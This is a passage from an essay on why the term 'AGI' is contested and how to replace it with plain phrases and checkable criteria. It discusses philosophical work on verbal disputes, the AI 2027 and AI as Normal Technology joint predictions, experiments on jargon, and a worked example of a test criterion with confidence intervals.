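Such a concept has to meet five conditions. It praises an achievement, the achievement has several parts, and people can reasonably rank those parts differently. Nobody can say in advance what will count as an achievement in new circumstances, and each side recognises that others contest its use of the word. Gallie saw that a dispute in which people use one word for different concepts could also meet all five, since the sides might be wrong to think they share a concept. So he added two more conditions. All sides must accept the authority of a common original, which he called an exemplar, and their rivalry must plausibly help to preserve or develop what was good about it.

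Whether "AGI" qualifies is debatable. Aguilera Briones finds that "intelligence", and with it "general intelligence", meets several of the conditions but leaves open whether it has an exemplar. The human mind is the obvious candidate, since most definitions of AGI measure machines against it. But people who define AGI by economic value may care about human labour rather than the human mind, in which case they and Chollet are arguing about different concepts. The last condition is easier to defend. Chollet's dissatisfaction with measures of skill led to the ARC-AGI tests, which the field might not otherwise have had.

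Plunkett and Sundell (2013) describe a more everyday version in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*. Two cooks taste the same chili, and one says it's spicy while the other says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and each may be saying something true by his or her own standard. But in a kitchen, calling the chili "spicy" means that nobody adds more spice, so each cook is also arguing for a standard of what should count as spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which people argue about how to use a word by using it.

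Their more serious example is a policy debate over whether waterboarding is torture. One speaker follows the United Nations in counting any severe suffering inflicted to punish or to get information. The other follows a former practice of the US Justice Department and counts only pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or lasting damage to the body. The two can agree on exactly what interrogators do to a prisoner and still have a great deal to argue about, because people treat an act differently once they accept that it is torture.

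Other philosophers think that Plunkett and Sundell claim too much. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that a dispute about values can be genuine without any negotiation over words, and that such a negotiation is not enough to make one. *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* (2023) argues that these negotiations are less common than Plunkett and Sundell suppose, partly because their account implies that speakers don't know what they are saying. These are serious problems for a theory of language, but they matter less to a committee chair, who only has to notice that the speakers want different things to happen.

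### Telling a contest from a confusion

The subscript gambit, which gives each meaning of a disputed word its own numbered term, is a quick way to test whether people are merely confused about the word or something depends on it. If Ruth and Omar are merely confused, they will accept "AGI-1" and "AGI-2" and get on with their work. If something depends on the word, each will want the unnumbered "AGI" for their own meaning. It also helps to ask whether the rival meaning surprises them. Confused people are usually relieved to discover it, whereas the rival supporters in Gallie's example already know about it.

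The most direct test is to ask what would change if everyone accepted the label. Calling a system AGI might release money under a contract, bring a rule into force, impress investors or tell researchers that they have reached their goal. If nothing would change, the parties can drop the word. Otherwise, they can restate the dispute as a question about whether that change should happen. For example, "Is waterboarding torture?" becomes "May interrogators waterboard prisoners?" In another of Plunkett and Sundell's cases, a radio debate over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete becomes a debate over whether a list of the century's greatest athletes should include a horse.

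"Is this model AGI?" can mean several things, because people attach different consequences to the answer. A regulator might ask whether a company should need a licence to sell a system that can break into well-protected networks unaided. A research funder might ask whether to keep funding work on general-purpose systems or spend the money on making them learn from fewer examples. Someone can support the licence and oppose the change in funding without contradiction, but that is hard to do when both decisions depend on whether the model counts as AGI.

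Restating the dispute lets two people who disagree about licences discuss costs, risks and who would enforce the rule, though it won't by itself make them agree. Plunkett and Sundell distinguish the topic of a dispute from the motive for having it. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy. Restating an argument over AGI makes the practical decision behind it explicit.

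Calling somebody else's dispute "merely verbal" also deserves caution. Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that this diagnosis implies the parties should stop. A company that benefits from the current use of a word would welcome the conclusion that the argument over it is empty.

### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

The fullest real attempt to separate words from predictions involved two widely read works from April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up dramatically. They expect AI to transform the world within a decade, possibly with superintelligence and nanofactories. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts gradual change like the change that followed electricity and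 the internet.

That July, Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which he and both writing teams revised until they were all satisfied with it. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

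The group kept using the term "AGI". They noted that different meanings of "strong AGI" had caused "substantial confusion" and chose one for the essay. Strong AGI would be something like "humans in the cloud", systems that learn, adapt, handle new situations, act on their own and coordinate with one another at least as well as the best people. Such systems could do virtually everything humans can, but faster and more cheaply.

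Fixing the meaning of "strong AGI" let the two sides agree on two conditional statements. First, AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When it automates one task, the people who did that task will probably move to another, and some other part of the work will become the bottleneck. Second, if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI in the next decade, the result will not be normal at all, since by definition the systems would be better than people at moving to the new tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would have failed in that case. The disagreement about whether AI is a normal technology had become, in large part, a disagreement about whether strong AGI will arrive within ten years.

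The two sides still disagree widely on that question. The essay gives the year by which each forecaster thinks strong AGI is as likely as not to exist, which is 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. When *AI 2027* came out, these median forecasts were 2028, 2031 and 2031, so even then its authors considered its 2027 scenario plausible but faster than their central guess. Kokotajlo, Lifland and two colleagues at the AI Futures Project released a revised forecasting model on 31 December 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no year, but they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

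Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with *AI 2027* about how much benchmark scores reveal. They believe a system could solve a benchmark's programming problems better than any person and still be unable to replace a software engineer. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap but considers it smaller, and it treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research. It expects that automation to set off rapid gains, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other outside limits to hold the automation back. Finally, *AI 2027* holds that giving strong AGI the right goals will be essential because other ways of controlling it will fail, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in those other ways.

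One remaining difference may be partly verbal. Narayanan and Kapoor treat strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, and they think nobody can build it in a laboratory without long experience of the real world. *AI 2027* predicts that AI companies will build it by automating their own research. If a company announced a system that had passed every internal test but had never worked for a customer, a second round of the test would show whether the two sides disagreed about what it would do on its first day in an office, or only about whether to call it strong AGI yet.

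### The shared predictions against 2026

Many of the shared predictions are hard to get wrong. The authors say it is "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system, without separate tuning for each test, will outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and that this could be true even of the ARC-AGI tests. They also say none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Almost no outcome could contradict either statement. They make a firmer prediction that most existing benchmarks will "saturate" within a few years, meaning that AI will match or beat human experts on all their tasks.

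The evidence so far supports that prediction, which has at least a year left to run. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports that models had started to saturate most major benchmarks by April 2026. When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was new, the best models scored under 1% on it, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard software, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The first Astra still had room for improvement on newer versions of some tests, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0.

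The authors agreed that in early 2029 AI systems "will not be able to independently discover new science", and this prediction has done badly. In November 2026 a research system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run (The Quantum Insider, November 2026, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

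A defender of the prediction could reply that people chose the problems, so the discoveries were not independent, or that mathematics is not science. Removing the words "independently" and "science" leaves two separate questions. The first is whether an AI system can solve a problem that experts have given it after failing to solve it for years. It can, so if the prediction was that it couldn't, the prediction was wrong by more than two years. The second is whether an AI system can choose its own question, carry out the experiments in a physical laboratory and establish something new about nature. The proofs don't answer that. If the prediction had specified which ability it was about, readers would not have to guess whether it has already failed.

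Other words in the essay need the same treatment, such as "long periods" in its claim that before strong AGI, AI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods". In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The best of these models can therefore often finish tasks that would take a person more than three working days. Whether that is a "long period" depends on what the essay means by the phrase.

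They also wrote that automating part of AI research would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so". In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Some people would call a doubling dramatic. Giving a number instead of writing "dramatically" would have avoided the question.

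### Why a middle ground is hard to find

The essay ends by saying that its writers were working together on metrics to show early on which of their two futures was coming. The clearest example of measurement work since then is a separate project, CRUX, launched in April 2026 by a collaboration of 17 researchers that includes Kapoor and Narayanan. CRUX tests AI on long, messy real-world tasks and studies a few attempts closely. In the first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, argues that benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI does in practice because they favour tasks that a computer can mark. This bears directly on the disagreement about the gap between scores and usefulness, which saturated benchmarks can't settle.

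In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can simply take a middle position between their view and that of *AI 2027*. The two works rest on different assumptions about how technology changes society, so someone who combines parts of each may end up with a contradictory view. The two sides also disagree about what their disagreement is. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks a great deal depends on whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly mentioned this in their original essay, because they think the main obstacles lie outside the technology and that a smarter system could not remove them by redesigning itself.

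They also differ over what a useful prediction looks like. When the *AI 2027* team asks what 2027 will be like, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will be pretty much like 2025. They decline to offer a scenario for 2035 or 2045 because they think the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make. The *AI 2027* team sees the missing scenario as a gap in the theory. This disagreement is about method, so changing the vocabulary would not settle it.

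But one of their exchanges looks like a case for the taboo test. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that evolution had never selected people for forecasting, so there was no reason to think people were near the limit. He was talking about the brain alone, whereas by "humans" Narayanan and Kapoor meant trained people, especially in teams and with simple software to help them. They wrote that they had read his reply several times and still could not work out where they disagreed with him.

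If the two sides stopped using the phrase "human ability", they would have to say whether AI will forecast elections better than a person working alone, and whether it will do better than a trained team with computers. Narayanan and Kapoor might accept that AI will beat the lone person, but they would certainly dispute that it will beat the team. They have found moderated conversations more productive than written rebuttals, because each side can ask what the other means before replying.

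## Choosing a plain phrase to replace a term

A writer who applies the taboo test has to replace the removed word, and a plain phrase is the obvious choice. Psychologists have tested plain wording on thousands of readers and found that it usually makes a text feel easier, but its other benefits are smaller and less certain.

### Experiments on jargon

Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, gave 650 Americans from an online panel three short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. About half read versions with ten technical terms in each paragraph, and the rest read versions with everyday synonyms. On a seven-point scale of how easy the text felt, readers gave the jargon versions an average of 4.57 and the plain versions 5.27. The wording accounted for about 11% of the variation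 in the ratings. Some participants could see a definition by moving the mouse over a term, but they found the text no easier. Hillary Shulman, one of the researchers, suggests in Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* that by the time readers see a definition, they already feel the message is not meant for them.

Jargon had a much smaller effect on support for the technologies. People who found the text harder to read resisted its message more, and those who resisted more were less supportive, but jargon lowered support in this way by only about 0.08 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured ease, resistance and support in a single sitting, so they could not show that one caused the next. They also did not test whether participants understood the paragraphs.

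*How to Put It Plainly?* (Kerwer, Stoll and colleagues, 2021) tested readers' understanding. About 1,100 of its 2,288 German participants read summaries of psychological research on resilience. Some read the technical terms without explanation, some also had a glossary, and the rest read everyday words in place of the terms, as one might write "feeling safe in relationships" instead of "secure attachment". Readers felt they understood more with either the glossary or the replacements. But they answered 68.8% of the questions correctly with replacements, 62.0% with a glossary and 63.6% with no explanation. This is the best evidence for replacing a term instead of defining it, although the advantage of replacement over no explanation is at the edge of statistical significance.

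Definitions can also fail in conversation, because listeners may keep using their own. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI, told 80,000 Hours about a panel whose moderator had defined AGI as something extreme. Panellists expected AGI within five years, yet thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten. When she asked some of them about the apparent tension, they replied, "What does AGI really mean?" and said that we more or less have it already.

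Difficult words matter less when people badly want the information. In *Don't dumb it down*, Shulman and Bullock (2020) ran an experiment with 393 people in the early weeks of the COVID-19 lockdowns. Jargon lowered ease of reading by 0.74 of a point in a text about federal emergency policy and by 0.47 in one about flood risk, but made no significant difference in one about the virus. The difference between the virus and emergency policy texts is fairly well supported, but the difference between the virus and flood texts just missed statistical significance. When two texts felt equally easy, readers found the one with jargon about a third of a point more credible, so an expert who removes every technical term may lose a little credibility.

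A mock-jury experiment suggests that jargon can change decisions. University of Florida's *Legal jargon increases guilty verdicts, reduces trust in judicial system* (2026) describes how Bullock asked more than 1,000 people to imagine serving on a jury. Half read testimony containing terms such as "defalcations", and the others read a plainer version with "misused funds". Those who read the jargon voted guilty more often, felt less sure of themselves and trusted the courts less. The announcement doesn't give the size of these effects. Stetson University's *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car* (2026) lists more of the substitutions. Bullock replaced "fraudulent conveyances" with "debt transfers", which removes an accusation of fraud as well as a difficult word, so the accusation may have caused some of the extra guilty verdicts.

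Some technical vocabulary may do no harm. In an experiment with 209 people, terms about research methods, such as "random assignment" and "causality", did not make an article about a cancer drug significantly harder to read. The participants may have learned these words at school, or the sample may have been too small to detect a small effect.

Many contested terms in AI policy, such as "agent", "open" and "control", are ordinary words, so their associations may matter more than their difficulty. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested the effect of the name alone. They showed each of 397 people, mostly in Britain, one of ten names for a system that makes or supports decisions. People thought "artificial intelligence" was more complex and more like a person than an "automated system". In a second experiment, 622 people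 read about a workplace decision, and only the name of the decision-maker varied. They considered the decision fairer and trusted it more when an "algorithm" made it than when "artificial intelligence" did.

However, the best-rated name depended on the setting. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for fairness and trust when the system evaluated an employee's performance, and the worst when it assigned maintenance work. The name made no significant difference to whether people thought a system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness.

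### How far the findings apply to policymakers

Nearly all these participants were members of the public. In *How to Communicate Science to the Public?*, König, Altenmueller and colleagues (2025) reviewed 171 publications and found that very few studies had sampled professionals. They recommend avoiding jargon, but they describe the evidence on factual knowledge as mixed and warn that simple language can make a scientist seem less expert.

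Martinez, Mollica and Gibson (2023) found in *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* that lawyers, like everyone else, remembered and understood contracts better in simplified language. According to Gizmodo, the lawyers scored 45% on recall of the legalese and over 50% on the simplified version, while other people scored 38% on the legalese. A second group of lawyers thought the simplified contracts were equally enforceable. In *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, calls the study misleading because of flaws in its design.

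Research on officials has mostly tested whether summaries help them use evidence, rather than how jargon affects them. In one trial covered by *Do evidence summaries increase health policy‐makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?*, a policy brief led people without an opinion to form one but did less to change existing opinions. Applying the jargon experiments to a minister or a legislative aide is therefore an extrapolation. It is reasonable because most legislators are lay readers on AI, but for an aide who has worked on AI for years, a plain phrase may lose more in precision than it gains in ease of reading.

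### When simple text misleads

Plain wording may also make readers overconfident. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, describe an "easiness effect" in which people who read an easy text about science agree with it more, trust their own judgement more and feel less need to ask an expert. These readers wrongly infer that the subject is easy because the text is. In their own experiment, with 43 students who believed that people cause climate change, the effect appeared only for claims that fitted this belief.

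Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, found a similar effect in animated videos. Their 179 participants, nearly all students, rated plain summaries of research 5.16 out of seven for credibility and scientific abstracts 4.56. Their confidence in their ability to evaluate the research rose from 3.11 with abstracts to 3.52 with plain summaries, still below the middle of the scale. They were not significantly readier to make a decision without further information. Showing them a video about the easiness effect beforehand made no difference.

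The easiness effect may be less robust than these results suggest. A well-known demonstration, reported in Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, had only 73 participants, and Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* expressed doubt that it would replicate. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks, 2025) found no such effect in 1,192 people, though they did think better of an author's integrity and goodwill when the text avoided jargon. This was by far the largest of these samples, so the easiness effect is a reason to replace jargon carefully rather than to keep it.

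Jargon can create false confidence as well. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, by Cruz and Lombrozo, reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. Technical terms made circular explanations more satisfying, even when the researchers had invented the terms. One explanation was that burning scented candles can change "base excision repair mechanisms" and so lead to bladder cancer. Readers assumed that the unfamiliar phrase filled the gap in the explanation. Adding technical terms to a complete explanation did not make it more satisfying.

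A sentence like "AGI will transform the economy" may satisfy people for the same reason. The sentence leaves out how the economy would change, but readers can suppose that the term "AGI" contains the explanation. A plain phrase makes the omission easier to see. Cruz and Lombrozo also found that the illusion shrank when people tried to write their own explanation, so asking readers to restate the claim in their own words is a useful check whether the writer used jargon or plain words. Lombrozo told Horizons that jargon is often a good sign of expertise, and does not want people to distrust every technical term.

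### Choosing the phrase

A writer should first ask what the term adds to the sentence, because sometimes it adds nothing. For example, "As we enter the age of AGI, schools must teach critical thinking" means almost the same thing without its opening clause.

According to Toner, people mainly use "AGI" either to predict a break, after which things will be very different, or to say that AI still has a long way to go. For those predicting a break, she recommends naming the milestone and explaining why it would change things. Her suggestions include AI that does all AI research and development, which could set off very rapid progress; AI as adaptable as people, which could permanently destroy jobs; AI that no longer needs humans for energy or chips and could therefore dispense with them; and conscious AI, which ought to change how people treat it.

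A writer could replace "Once we have AGI, the pension system will collapse" with the more specific "If AI takes over most paid work, contributions from wages will no longer cover pensions." An economist, who could dispute only the meaning of "AGI" in the original, can now dispute the prediction about work, or accept it and propose another way of paying for pensions.

Toner suggests that writers who claim AI has a long way to go use the phrase "AI that's far more capable than what we have today", or "superintelligence" if they want a single term.

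The phrase should name an ability or an event, and the writer should know which. "AI that can do any office job" names an ability, while "Companies replace most of their office staff with AI" names an event, which depends on prices, laws and managers' decisions as well as on what the AI can do.

The phrase should also be short, because people are more likely to keep using one they can repeat from memory. OpenAI's charter uses eight words after "highly autonomous systems" to define AGI, and journalists covering the Astra launch ended up with three different versions. People will abbreviate a phrase that runs to several lines, probably to the word it replaced.

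Finally, the writer can show the phrase to somebody who would benefit from misreading it and ask them to name the least impressive thing it covers. Klein and Buchanan's "systems that can replace human beings in cognitively demanding jobs" would have failed this check, since a critic immediately named the calculator as an example. Adding "without a person operating them" excludes the calculator but not the automatic telephone switchboard. Any phrase can be misread, so the writer can stop revising once the remaining misreadings would not change the decision.

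If readers need the old term to find a law or a body of research, the writer can mention it once, beside the plain phrase, and use the plain phrase after that.

### Six sentences rewritten

| Term | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source AI | Open-source AI should be exempt from licensing. | A company should not need a licence for a model that anyone can download and run. |
| Agent | Agents need human oversight. | AI software should ask a person each time before it spends money or deletes files. |
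| Hallucination | Hallucinations make this model unsuitable for legal work. | This model sometimes cites court cases that don't exist, so lawyers shouldn't rely on it. |
| Alignment | Companies must solve alignment before they build stronger systems. | Before companies build stronger systems, they must know how to make them follow their developers' instructions when nobody is watching. |
| Loss of control | Advanced AI could lead to loss of control. | People might be unable to shut down an AI system that is doing harm. |
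| Superintelligence | Governments should prepare for superintelligence. | Governments should prepare for AI that does scientific research better than any team of people. |

Some people call a model "open source" if anyone can download it, while others also expect the developer to release the code and information about the training data. The rewrite mentions only downloading, which matters to a regulator because nobody can recall the copies. But it leaves out the terms of use. Supporters of open-source software would have good reason to object, because a company could forbid people to modify its model and still qualify for the exemption.

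"Agent" can mean anything from a chatbot that books a table to a program that works unattended for days. If a rule instead lists actions, such as spending money or deleting files, a committee can picture what it requires, and a company can't escape it by calling its product an assistant. But the rule covers only what it lists, so it could miss software that breaks into a hospital's network without spending money or deleting files. Adding "or does anything else that can't be undone" would extend the rule but lead to arguments about what can be undone.

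"Hallucination" suggests a mind that perceives things that aren't there, and a lawyer can't tell from the word what to look for. The new sentence describes a specific error, but it leaves out others, such as misreporting what the judge decided in a real case. "Says things that are false" would cover both, but it would also cover a model that accurately repeats a mistake from a document the lawyer gave it, which is a separate problem and needs a different remedy.

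Replacing "alignment" with a plain phrase requires saying whose wishes the system should follow, which the term leaves open. If the phrase names the developers, many readers will object that the system should obey its users, the law or ordinary morality instead. They already disagreed about this, but the vague term made the disagreement hard to see. A system that faithfully helped a criminal developer would also fit the phrase, so anyone who uses "alignment" to mean that a system has good values needs a different phrase.

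The rewrite of "loss of control" describes an emergency that engineers can plan for and rehearse. It omits a slower loss of control, in which people keep the off switch but hospitals and banks depend on the system so heavily that nobody dares to use it. Someone worried about that should describe it separately, because a better off switch would not help.

The last rewrite describes something a science ministry could start planning for, and a company can't meet that description just by calling its chatbot a superintelligence. But the rewrite leaves out other things a superintelligence might do better than people, such as persuasion or military strategy. "Scientific research" is also vague. AI has already solved mathematical problems that had defeated experts for decades, so some readers will say the time to prepare has passed.

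Each of these rewrites is narrower than the original. A writer who means something broader can add a sentence for each further point. This takes more space, but it shows which of her worries she can defend.

### How plain phrases fail

A short, clear phrase can still be unfair. "AI built on stolen books" assumes that training a model on a book without permission is theft, and authors and AI companies disagree about that. "AI that helps doctors" is biased in AI's favor, since whether it helps may be the question under debate. A fair phrase is one that both sides could use to state their own view. For example, an author and an AI company could each use "AI that learned from books without the authors' permission" in an argument.

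Other phrases fail because people interpret them in very different ways. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra complains that this happens with "bloodless phrases" such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all", which also make people's eyes glaze over. Neither is jargon, but it isn't obvious whether comforting a patient is a cognitive task, or how many exceptions "virtually all" allows. If AI can do 95% of a job's 20 tasks, the employer may still need a person to do the remaining one.

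Toner's phrase "far more capable than what we have today" is vague in another way, because a reader in 2028 will understand "today" differently from someone who heard it in a 2026 speech. Naming a date or a system, as in "far more capable than GPT-6 Astra", gives a fixed point of comparison, though readers can still disagree about how much "far" means.

Cotra proposes describing in detail the consequences that made the ability worth worrying about. Her example is a population of AI systems that could sustain itself if every human died. Toner likewise suggests vivid events, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year or probes leaving for other stars at close to the speed of light. Toner prefers energy to economic statistics because some of the people who have thought most about such a transformation believe those statistics might not reflect it.

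Vivid events are hard to reinterpret as something milder, and they expose disagreements that "AGI" conceals. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, and she suspects that many people who say we already have AGI would find that view absurd. But her remedy suits people who expect radical change. Talking about star probes doesn't help a city council decide whether to buy transcription software, and an official who finds such events ridiculous may dismiss a more modest warning too.

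### When a phrase is not enough

A plain phrase is enough when the reader only has to follow an argument and every reasonable interpretation leads to the same advice. "AI can write convincing scam emails in any language, so banks should warn their customers" needs no threshold for "convincing". A writer needs a checkable criterion when someone has to decide whether what the phrase describes has happened, for example to settle a bet or enforce a rule.

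Precise definitions also matter more as powerful AI gets closer. In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for people who expect powerful AI within a few years. Advice on how urgently to act then depends on which definition the adviser has in mind, as in RAND's exercises.

She takes "full automation of AI R&D" as an example. The phrase is clear enough for a speech, but people could argue indefinitely about "full", since a company might keep a few researchers for reasons that have little to do with what its AI can do. So she counts the research as fully automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on the relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. No company is likely to run that experiment, so forecasters would have to estimate the result, but those who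 use her test would at least be estimating the same thing.

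## Writing a criterion that can be checked

Cotra's 25% test defines "full", but two people using it could still disagree about which company is the leader and which benchmarks are relevant. For outsiders to be able to apply a criterion, its writers have to make such choices in advance, and most of them are easy to make once someone has noticed them.

"AI will do office work as well as people" is a good practice sentence because it contains no jargon and hardly anyone would ask what it means. Suppose an adviser has said it to a labour ministry, which is now considering an expensive scheme to retrain office staff for other jobs.

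### The parts, one at a time

The purpose comes first because it determines which mistake is worse. If the ministry only wants a warning, a false alarm leads only to a few unnecessary meetings. If it is about to spend the whole retraining budget, it needs firmer evidence. Aguilera Briones similarly accepts false positives in definitions meant to trigger protective action early, but not in those meant to settle publicly whether AGI has arrived. The ministry decides to commit the money only on firm evidence.

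Next, the ministry has to specify which system it means. "AI" could mean one product, or whichever of fifty products does best on each task. An employer could buy several, but someone would have to choose between their answers. A test that picks the best answer after marking gives AI help it won't have at work. The ministry therefore chooses a single system on public sale.

The criterion must also list the system's tools. NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments on draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. ExecutiveGov reports that the draft treats internet access as an especially consequential choice because a model can search for the answers. Office staff look things up as part of their work, so the ministry allows internet access but uses tasks whose answers haven't been published. It rules out human help, but allowing help would also have been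 legitimate if the criterion had specified it.

The tasks need more care, since whoever picks them can largely decide the result. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter included at least some items because they were readily available. One of its examples is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

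The ministry asks 200 employers for a list of the work they gave their office staff last month and picks one task at random from each list. It divides the work into ten kinds, such as answering customers and running the payroll, and takes 20 tasks of each kind. It leaves out greeting visitors and carrying boxes, so its claim now covers only office work done at a computer.

"People" could mean a trainee, a typical employee or the best accountant in the country. The ministry's comparator is employees who have at least two years' experience of the kind of work in question and use their normal software, including AI. It allows AI because it wants to know whether employers will still need the person, and an employee who gets better results with an AI system than the system gets alone is still worth paying.

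The threshold should be based on how well the comparison group does the same work. Suppose that in a large pilot study, managers accepted 80% of experienced employees' work without corrections. "As well as people" would then mean "managers accept more than 80% of the system's work without corrections". Requiring 100% would hold the system to a standard that the staff don't meet. A more careful test would give the same tasks to employees and the system and compare the results task by task, because the pilot's 80% is an estimate.

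A numerical threshold is clear only if it specifies what is being measured. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. They don't say in that recommendation whether the 50% refers to tasks, working hours or money, and a laboratory could easily meet the threshold by one of these measures but not by another.

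Without limits on cost and time, a developer could pass by having its system draft each letter a thousand times and submitting the best one. The NIST draft also recommends controlling costs, because letting a model reason for longer can inflate its performance. The ministry allows one attempt per task, which must take no longer than a working day and cost no more than an experienced employee's wages for the same work.

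The ministry must also choose whether to test AI's ability or its use. A criterion for use might be that a fifth of large employers have stopped hiring for some kind of office work because AI does it. Neither criterion can replace the other. As Aguilera Briones points out, a system can displace workers because it is cheap, even if it doesn't match their ability. The ministry tests for ability because it wants to start retraining before the jobs are lost.

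Finally, the ministry has the national statistics office run the test, because the office has no stake in the result. Managers from other firms mark the work without knowing who or what produced it, and developers don't see the tasks beforehand. NIST launched a testing programme on this principle in July 2026, using data that developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The ministry also sets a deadline, because otherwise the adviser could respond to every failure by saying that success will come later.

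The finished criterion reads as follows:

> By 31 December 2028, a single AI system on public sale will do office work in a test, and managers will accept more than 80% of its results without corrections. The national statistics office will randomly select 200 tasks, one from each of 200 employers and 20 from each of ten kinds of computer-based office work. The system will have the files, software and internet access an employee would have, but no human help and only one attempt at each task. No attempt may take longer than a working day or cost more than an experienced employee's wages for the same task. Three managers from other firms will judge each result by majority vote, without knowing whether a person or the system produced it. The system passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its acceptance rate is above 80% and the managers accept at least 10 of its 20 results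 for each kind of work.

The adviser can still say the short sentence in a speech and put the long one in a footnote. The long one ends with two conditions because a sample can be unrepresentative by chance and an average can hide a complete failure.

### How many tasks to test

Suppose the ministry first tries the test with only 50 tasks, and the system succeeds at 40. That is 80% of the sample, but another 50 tasks would probably have given a different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how far off the figure might be. If the test were repeated many times with new samples of tasks, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true success rate.

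For results that are either a pass or a fail, the Wilson interval works well even in small samples. It includes every possible true rate p that is reasonably compatible with the observed share p̂ in n tasks, which means every p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

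For 40 successes in 50, this comes to 0.779 ± 0.109, or about 67% to 89%. That interval includes rates below 80%, so the test has not shown that the system's true rate is above 80%. With 90 successes in 100, the interval is about 83% to 94%, which is high enough to show this.

What the ministry should do with the smaller result depends on its purpose. If it wants only a warning, it might reasonably treat 40 successes in 50 as one, because a rate above 80% is quite possible. It should test more tasks before spending its retraining budget.

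Setting p to 0.8 in the inequality shows how high the score must be for the whole interval to lie above 80%. The system needs at least 46 successes out of 50, 88 out of 100 or 172 out of 200. A system that is only slightly better than the threshold will therefore usually fail a small test. If its true rate is 85%, it will pass a 50-task test about one time in nine, a 200-task test about four times in ten, and a 1,000-task test nearly every time. The ministry's 200-task test protects it against spending the money too early, but will often reject a system whose true rate is above 80%.

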